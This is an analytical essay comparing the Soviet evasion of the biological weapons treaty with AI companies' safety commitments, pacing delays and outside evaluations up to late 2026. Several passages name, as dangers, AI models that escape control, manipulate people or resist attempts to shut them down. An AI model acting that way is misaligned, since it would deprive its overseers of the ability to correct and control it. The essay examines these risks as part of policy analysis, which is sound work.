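At the end of 1971, within weeks of that vote, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to be civilian. The expansion was meant to exploit the new molecular genetics, whose hazards Western biologists were soon debating at Asilomar. Scientists promoted this program too, and Leitenberg names a few senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences among those who kept it going.

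Soviet leaders may have thought the Americans were cheating as well. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the American program had continued in secret. They stopped in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that the ruse made no difference, and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers available to him. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

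An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979 killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The National Security Archive traces the first brief report to a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany that October. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a military laboratory. Meselson found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse, he led a team that interviewed survivors and studied local health records. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Even the scientist who had done most to bring about the ban could not recognize the clearest sign of a breach without access to the city.

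Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal papers that show how Soviet officials reacted. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft that would have offered the Americans some information. Five days later, Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all earlier claims that the country had never had such weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the offer the next day and apologized for its "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

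The American and British ambassadors formally protested on May 14. The official who oversaw the arms industry then wrote Mikhail Gorbachev an account so selective that Hoffman thinks officials were lying even to their own president. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Gorbachev repeatedly told Western leaders the same, although Leitenberg is certain from the documents that he knew otherwise.

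Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the people in charge, but Leitenberg says he did neither. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to British and American visitors. Talks on how to arrange the visits ended without result in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

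Political scientists use the term "rhetorical adoption" for a government endorsing a norm in words without changing conduct that would be hard to give up. The Soviet Union is an extreme example, because its conduct got worse as it endorsed the norm. Ukraine gave an excuse for using landmines again, which other governments could dispute, whereas Soviet officials denied breaking the norm at all. They clearly understood it, since from 1949 they had run a campaign falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons.

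### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information, and in 1995 they began negotiating a binding protocol with declarations, site visits and investigations of suspected breaches. On July 25, 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that his government could not support the draft "even with changes".

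Whitehair and Brugger summarize Mahley's reasons in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. He thought inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful in a guilty country, but could expose American companies' trade secrets and U.S. work on defenses against biological attack. These objections are compatible, since inspectors on a short visit could learn a secret process at a legitimate factory but miss a weapon hidden at another. Mahley also accused other countries of using the talks to undermine export controls.

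The United States was the only country at the talks to reject the protocol. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Bill Clinton's White House, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" it. The delegations could not agree on a final report because they were divided over whether to blame the United States.

Meselson puts much of the blame on the drug industry's trade association, which he says assumed, without asking its members, that inspections would hurt them. Over lunch after the talks had collapsed, Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him, "We would welcome verification!" Vagelos explained that a drug factory has few secrets worth stealing, though he would not have opened Merck's research laboratories. This is one executive's opinion, recalled years later. By contrast, during the talks on a chemical weapons treaty, which does provide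 for inspections, the chemical companies Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help design them, partly to improve their industry's reputation.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. The most advanced proposals are for two new bodies, one to promote international cooperation and the other to review scientific developments. By late August 2026, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But they were still settling what future discussions on verification might cover. Italy's ambassador warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

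The last five-day session opened on December 7. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons (*UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Even if the session succeeds, the treaty will have no inspectors for some time.

### What a declaration is worth

Most members probably do comply. But their saying so is hardly evidence of it, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that 95 of 100 governments obey a ban, five cheat, and all 100 say they obey it. Before one of them speaks, the chance that it complies is 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. Its statement changes these odds according to Bayes' rule, in which P stands for probability:

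odds after = odds before × P(statement if it complies) / P(statement if it cheats)

Compliant governments and cheats all make the statement, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. Suppose inspectors then ask for access, and 90 percent of compliant governments would agree but only 20 percent of cheats. If a government agrees, the chance that it is compliant rises to about 99 percent, and if it refuses, the chance falls to about 70 percent. These invented numbers illustrate why refusing inspection is a reason for suspicion but not proof of guilt. The United States refused in 2001, and no evidence has emerged that it was hiding a weapons program.

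A stronger norm can make governments' declarations less informative. Some governments will admit to having a weapon that is merely unpopular, but once it becomes shameful, they have every reason to deny it. We would then see universal condemnation whether governments had internalized the norm or only feared exposure. Fear of exposure probably explains the Soviet denials, since Yazov was concerned that the government would contradict itself.

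A treaty without verification may still do some good. Meselson cites a former Soviet negotiator, who imagined officials discussing whether to start a weapons program. Without a treaty, nobody would object, but with one, someone from the foreign ministry could ask what would happen if other governments found out. Hoffman's documents show roughly this argument taking place in Moscow, over whether to reveal an existing program, and the Foreign Ministry lost it within a week. The objection may have more effect in a government that has not yet started a program.

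The same problem affects AI companies. All six signatories of the White House accord say they will monitor their models, but a careless company would say the same. The accord's auditors could distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but they don't have to tell the public what they find.

### Germs and AI compared

The biological weapons treaty handles dual use, where the same work can heal or harm, by allowing or banning work according to its purpose. A similar rule could forbid people to use AI to design a pathogen. It would not address loss of control, because a developer whose model escapes never intended the harm. Rules against that danger have to require precautions, such as running a test before release. This is an advantage, because it is easier for an outsider with access to check whether a company ran a test than to find out why a laboratory grows anthrax.

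AI developers would find it harder than bioweapons makers to hide their buildings, since training a frontier model takes an enormous data center. But the Sverdlovsk laboratory was a known building, and outsiders still argued for more than a decade about what had happened inside. Insiders are a better source, and those in AI can speak more freely. Pasechnik had to flee his country to tell what he knew, whereas Jacob Coxon only had to resign from Anthropic. AI insiders would lose much of this freedom if a government took over frontier development and classified it.

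Meselson thinks the main obstacle to making a simple biological weapon is deciding to do it, because the work takes little money or sophistication. A norm among governments can't stop a lone attacker, such as whoever mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a norm among those companies could achieve more. But millions of people can use a released model, and a company can't recall one that others have downloaded, so models have to be tested before release. Meselson's argument about cheap weapons also applies to AI. The US and Chinese governments both have a selfish reason to keep the public from using a model that could help an amateur obtain a pathogen, whatever they think about machines escaping control.

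Slowing AI would require a much larger sacrifice than giving up biological weapons did. Nixon gave up weapons that his own armed services hardly wanted, while a company that slows down gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. AI companies would also risk more from inspection than drug companies would, because their most valuable secrets are in the research that evaluators would need to see. The Soviet Union broke the ban for the sake of weapons that, by Leitenberg's account, could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska. Governments and companies would be far more tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow AI, so they would have little reason to trust one without inspection.

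## Have the norms been internalized, or adopted only in words?

An AI company has internalized a norm when its people follow it without debate or calculation. Its statements can't show whether they do, because it's possible to endorse a norm while breaking it, as the Soviet Union did when it condemned biological weapons while making them. By the end of 2026 there was better evidence: researchers had scored companies against their earlier promises, outside evaluators had spent weeks inside Anthropic, and Anthropic had postponed training a model.

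### How words and conduct come apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organization might keep a policy it doesn't follow. Organizations adopt many rules and departments because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Strictly enforcing the rules would disrupt the work, so managers keep the rules separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They leave goals vague, avoid inspecting results and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. An AI company would be decoupled if its policy staff wrote a careful safety framework and its engineers released models without consulting it. This could happen without anyone lying, and the policy staff may sincerely believe what they wrote.

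*The Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 1999) describes how a government's conduct can come to match its words. In its "spiral model", a government first represses its people, then denies that foreigners have any right to criticize it. Under pressure from campaigners at home and abroad, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners, which give local critics room to organize and promises to quote. Later it writes the norm into its laws and stops disputing it, though abuses continue. It follows the norm consistently only in the last phase. In this model, leaders change their tactics early and their preferences late. *Why Comply?* (Checkel, 2001) argues that the model doesn't make clear why leaders are open to persuasion only after campaigners have put pressure on them.

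Insincere words can also bind the people who speak them. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig studied why the European Union admitted the countries of central and eastern Europe even though several members expected to lose money or influence. For decades those members had described the union as a community for all of Europe's democracies, so when new democracies applied, opponents could not refuse them without looking like hypocrites. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment, and it works only if somebody quotes the words back and the speaker cares what the audience thinks. David Sacks tried it in September 2026, when he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before any law required it. Anthropic announced a delay eleven weeks later, though there is no evidence that his dare was the reason.

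Checkel distinguishes governments that comply out of calculation, changing their behavior when incentives change but keeping their old aims, from those persuaded to want something different. He compared how Germany and Ukraine responded to European norms of more inclusive citizenship. Calculation better explained the response in Germany, which had a long history and organized interests, while persuasion mattered more in Ukraine, a new state where many officials were novices. Frontier AI companies are young too, which may make them easier to persuade. But the more they depend on investors and customers, the more they resemble Germany, where calculation mattered more.

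A company that follows a norm because it expects to benefit may behave the same day to day as one that has internalized it, so a test has to find situations in which the two would act differently. These theories suggest five such situations.

- The company complies when compliance is expensive.
- It complies when no outsider can see.
- The practice survives a new leader, or a rival that abandons it.
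- After a breach, the company makes an excuse and accepts that the norm applied to it.
- Newcomers learn the practice as an ordinary part of the job.

The test of excuses is weaker than the other four because a company that had fully internalized a norm would rarely need to make excuses.

### Grades for old promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had made the eight White House commitments of 2023. The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and searched for public evidence of each one. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting the files that contain their models, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

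The companies that received those zeros may still have guarded their files. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose how gets no credit, and there are good reasons to keep security details private. The study therefore measured disclosure better than conduct, and it can't show what companies do unobserved.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined how companies had carried out the promises they made in Seoul. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. The paper scored them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would still have reached only 52 percent. Airlines and nuclear plants set a high standard for a practice that was two years old, so the low scores are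 weak evidence about the companies' good faith. The range of scores is more informative, because the frameworks would probably resemble each other more if companies had adopted a shared standard and not merely a shared type of document.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing a loss of control. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its choice of indicators is not neutral. The index is also a tool for spreading norms, because it ranks companies against their peers and can embarrass them.

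### When a promise becomes expensive

Several companies loosened their frameworks as the dangers they described came closer. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to publicly acknowledge any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Google DeepMind instead expanded its framework in September, adding two dangers: models that manipulate people and models that resist attempts to shut them down.

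The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Under the new version, it would consider a delay mainly if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped alone while competitors pressed ahead. Although the revision weakened pacing, it strengthened two other candidate norms, publishing and outside scrutiny, by committing Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and get outside reviews of some of them. Five months later Kaplan signed the employees' request for ways to slow the whole field down, which at least fits the reason he had given.

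OpenAI made its best-known promise about resources in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. The promise ended in May 2024, when the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share.

Companies that publicly broke a promise usually made excuses. Google took about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to publish its first safety report on the model, and explained that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking a commitment it had made in Seoul. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, a spokesman said it was not a frontier model. Neither company claimed that such reports were pointless. After xAI launched Grok 4 without a report in July 2025,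 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI by name, and it published one the next month. This is how peers enforce a norm, but the researchers only had to write a few sentences on social media, and xAI only had to publish a document.

Holding back a product costs more. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was skilled at hacking, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction thus served a purpose and was temporary, as pacing is supposed to be. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for caution, since the hacking of a customer's bank account would have hurt its business.

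### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. He also listed what Anthropic had already done without one.

News reports conflated several of these actions. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. This is the six-week delay in most headlines. Anthropic had also held back the general release of some finished models because the filters that catch misuse were not good enough, and it had limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces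 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling both delays "costly".

It is less obvious whether the six weeks hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. He added that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if its safety work was unsatisfactory in January. But Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors reward caution, the delay is weaker evidence of conviction. Anthropic's leaders could not have counted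 on that reaction, though, and one day's share price is a poor measure of the damage from losing a lead.

The reassignment of staff is harder to explain as a gesture. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company can announce a delay and then work faster to make up for it, but that is much harder with fewer people building models.

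Calculation could still account for much of this. More than 100 protesters had gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Democrats had just won the House, and their leader had called AI regulation a top priority. In the spiral model, a company under this much pressure makes tactical concessions. But Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop unilaterally in February, and it still delayed a model unilaterally in November. Its conduct was stricter than its stated commitments, which is the opposite of what decoupling predicts.

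The waiting period is the action closest to a general rule of pacing. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed that a law should set this period at 60 to 90 days to begin with. A little arithmetic shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose that a company finishes a new frontier model every c days and that all work on the next one stops during a wait of w days. Its pace then falls to

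c / (c + w)

of what it was. If c is 120, an invented but not unreasonable figure, a 14-day wait slows the company by 10 percent, a 60-day wait by a third, and a 90-day wait by 43 percent. Halving the pace would take a wait of 120 days. These are upper limits, because work doesn't stop: staff can go on using the previous model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that AI will be beyond control after six more generations, in which case the waits would postpone disaster by 84 days. His main objection is that Amodei wants every company to adopt the longer wait but won't adopt it alone. In Häggström's view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. People who agree with him call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise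 Awareness".

Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be made safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The wait also gives people two weeks to look for faults in a new model before it helps design its successor and can pass them on, a benefit that Häggström's sum leaves out. Two weeks is a short time for that, and BNN Bloomberg reads the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors. As evidence of internalization, the wait shows a company following its own rule only as far as commercial pressure allows.

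Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", and he has never claimed that it requires rivals to share his convictions. His best example of how it works is recruitment. When a candidate joins his company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Companies that adopt a practice for this reason are acting out of self-interest, and they should keep it only as long as recruits care about it.

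Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and may therefore praise a practice without caring about it. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. This would be an example of what Kuran calls preference falsification. The mistake might do no harm, since it would still lead companies to adopt good practices, but they could easily abandon those practices once somebody checked whether recruits cared.

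### Evaluators at the next desk

Outside evaluators with good access could detect decoupling, because they can compare a company's documents with its daily work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that good evaluators need independence and should hold no shares in the company they examine. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

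METR's first large assessment appeared on November 5. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting a month before Amodei's first essay. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

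The public saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. This reason is both commercial and safety-related, because giving rivals a faster method would work against pacing. Two of the candidate norms, transparency and pacing, conflict here, and a company that wants to keep its secrets can always appeal to pacing. The arrangement did allow METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

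METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, in the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The review also exposed a small case of decoupling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly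 two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it expressed more confidence than the company had. Outsiders would not have learned this if METR had not had access to the private version.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR is now at both companies, so a handful of people are doing much of the checking for two of the world's leading developers.

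Evaluators would have been useful at OpenAI earlier that year, when executives dismissed the internal warnings described in the *New York Times* report that Basu summarizes. A year before, OpenAI had earned the highest score of any company for keeping its White House commitments. The two findings are compatible because the study behind that score used public documents and the warnings were private. Together they look very much like what Meyer and Rowan described. However, the report concerns particular decisions at one company, and managers in a workplace with thousands of employees will always reject some warnings, a few of them rightly.

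Embedded evaluation could also become ceremonial. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled who should pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture may be expert, but its large stake in the growth of AI makes it hard to call disinterested.

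### Following every rule and drifting anyway

The tests so far assume that following safety procedures makes a company safer. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* disputes this. It compares the *Challenger* disaster, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In each case, insiders had raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers had followed procedure in overruling them. An organization can therefore follow all its safety procedures and still move closer to disaster.

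Besides pressure to deliver and the division of labor, the paper names two other causes of drift. First, people take each success without an accident as evidence of safety, as happened when shuttles kept returning with damaged seals. Second, outside overseers gradually become colleagues of the people they oversee. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers when they objected.

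All four causes are easy to find in AI. When a model passes its tests and does no harm, the next release is easier to approve, even if the tests could not have detected the problem. The OpenAI warnings were information that failed to change decisions. METR's evaluators share an office with the people they assess, and after a few years of pleasant cooperation the evaluators might trust those people as the regulator trusted Boeing.

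The three cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure, a weakness the paper partly acknowledges. All three organizations failed, which is why investigators documented them so well. Many others worked under the same pressures, drifted a little and corrected themselves. The paper also does not measure drift inside any AI company. Its evidence there consists mainly of incidents, resignations and published policies, which would also fit a company that was careless from the start.

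Finnemore and Sikkink think that repeated procedures can slowly change what people value, so a routine adopted for show may end in real commitment. But repetition can also make people lose sight of a procedure's purpose. A company where nobody questions the safety test may have internalized the duty to run it but forgotten the duty to act on the result. The way to tell is to ask when a test last stopped something. By that standard, Anthropic's delay of a release because its filters fell short is better evidence of internalization than many models passing their tests.

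### What newcomers learn

Every doctor goes through medical school, and a state can take away the license of one who ignores what it taught, but nobody needs a license to train an AI model. The main international guidelines for computer science degrees, which professional societies revised in 2023, include a unit on society, ethics and the profession. It covers far more than catastrophe and gives little guidance on testing a model for dangerous abilities. Students who want to specialize in AI safety can find courses and fellowships, many funded by the donors who built the field, but other students can easily graduate without any training in it. Most of the AI experts in the survey described earlier had not heard of instrumental convergence, one of AI safety's founding arguments, so it is evidently not part of ordinary training.

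Conferences come closer to setting a routine, because researchers' careers depend on them. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Many researchers found the statement awkward to write, and the next year the organizers folded it into a checklist. Finnemore and Sikkink would regard such a checklist as a sign of habit rather than the ceremony Meyer and Rowan would see in it. But it applies only to academic papers, and frontier companies increasingly don't publish their most important results.

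Research on safety is growing from a small base. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that it made up about 2 percent of the articles on AI published between 2017 and 2022. The definition was broad, so work on extreme risks was a smaller share still. The figure covers the years before the public warnings and may be out of date. It is also a poor guide to safety work at companies, where management can change the share quickly, as Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 model builders shows. Management could reverse such a transfer just as quickly, so it doesn't by itself show that safety has become a professional norm.

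### The four norms against the five tests

| Norm | When costly | When unobserved | After a change of leaders or rivals | Excuses for breaches | Routine training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Partly: a few releases waited for better safeguards | Mostly unknown; executives at OpenAI dismissed internal warnings | Partly: tests continue, but OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival does | Yes | For specialists only |
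| Publish a safety policy | Hardly tested, because publishing is cheap | Does not apply to the document; Anthropic's private report was less confident than its public one | Yes, though companies have loosened the contents | Yes: "experimental", "not a frontier model" | Weak: checklists for papers, not for companies |
| Admit outside scrutiny | Partly: Anthropic accepted an awkward review but redacted much of the evidence | Unknown: outsiders can't see what evaluators don't get to see | Too new to tell | Yes: confidentiality | No agreed standards yet |
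| Slow down when safeguards lag | Once, for at least six weeks, at one company | Unknown: only insiders could check the 14-day wait | No: Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone, citing rivals | Yes: competitors and China | No agreed way to judge when safeguards lag |

None of the norms passes all five tests. Publishing a safety policy is the most widespread norm and the least demanding, so its good record after a change of government is weak evidence of conviction. Pacing has the worst record on paper, but the largest single sacrifice for any of the norms was made for it. The column on unobserved conduct has the least evidence, which embedded evaluators could supply if companies let them publish what they find.

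Most companies are somewhere in the middle of the spiral model. They accept the first three norms in principle, dispute the details and make excuses for their lapses. Anthropic has begun to make concessions on pacing, while Nvidia still denies that the pacing norm requires anything beyond finishing a product.

The debate and attention around all four norms show that internalization is incomplete, since people no longer argue for a fully internalized norm or remark on compliance with it. The head of a drug company does not write an essay to announce that he will test a medicine before selling it, and the company's share price would not move if he did. By contrast, Amodei has written two essays about caution, and his company's decision to wait six weeks was news around the world. Loud debate is normal while a norm is spreading, and it may help settle what the norm requires.

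Silence would not prove that the norm has been internalized, because people can also get used to breaches, as NASA did with damaged seals on the space shuttle. Researchers at rival companies objected when Grok 4 was released without a safety report. If a frontier model appeared without one in 2028 and nobody objected, the norm would have disappeared.
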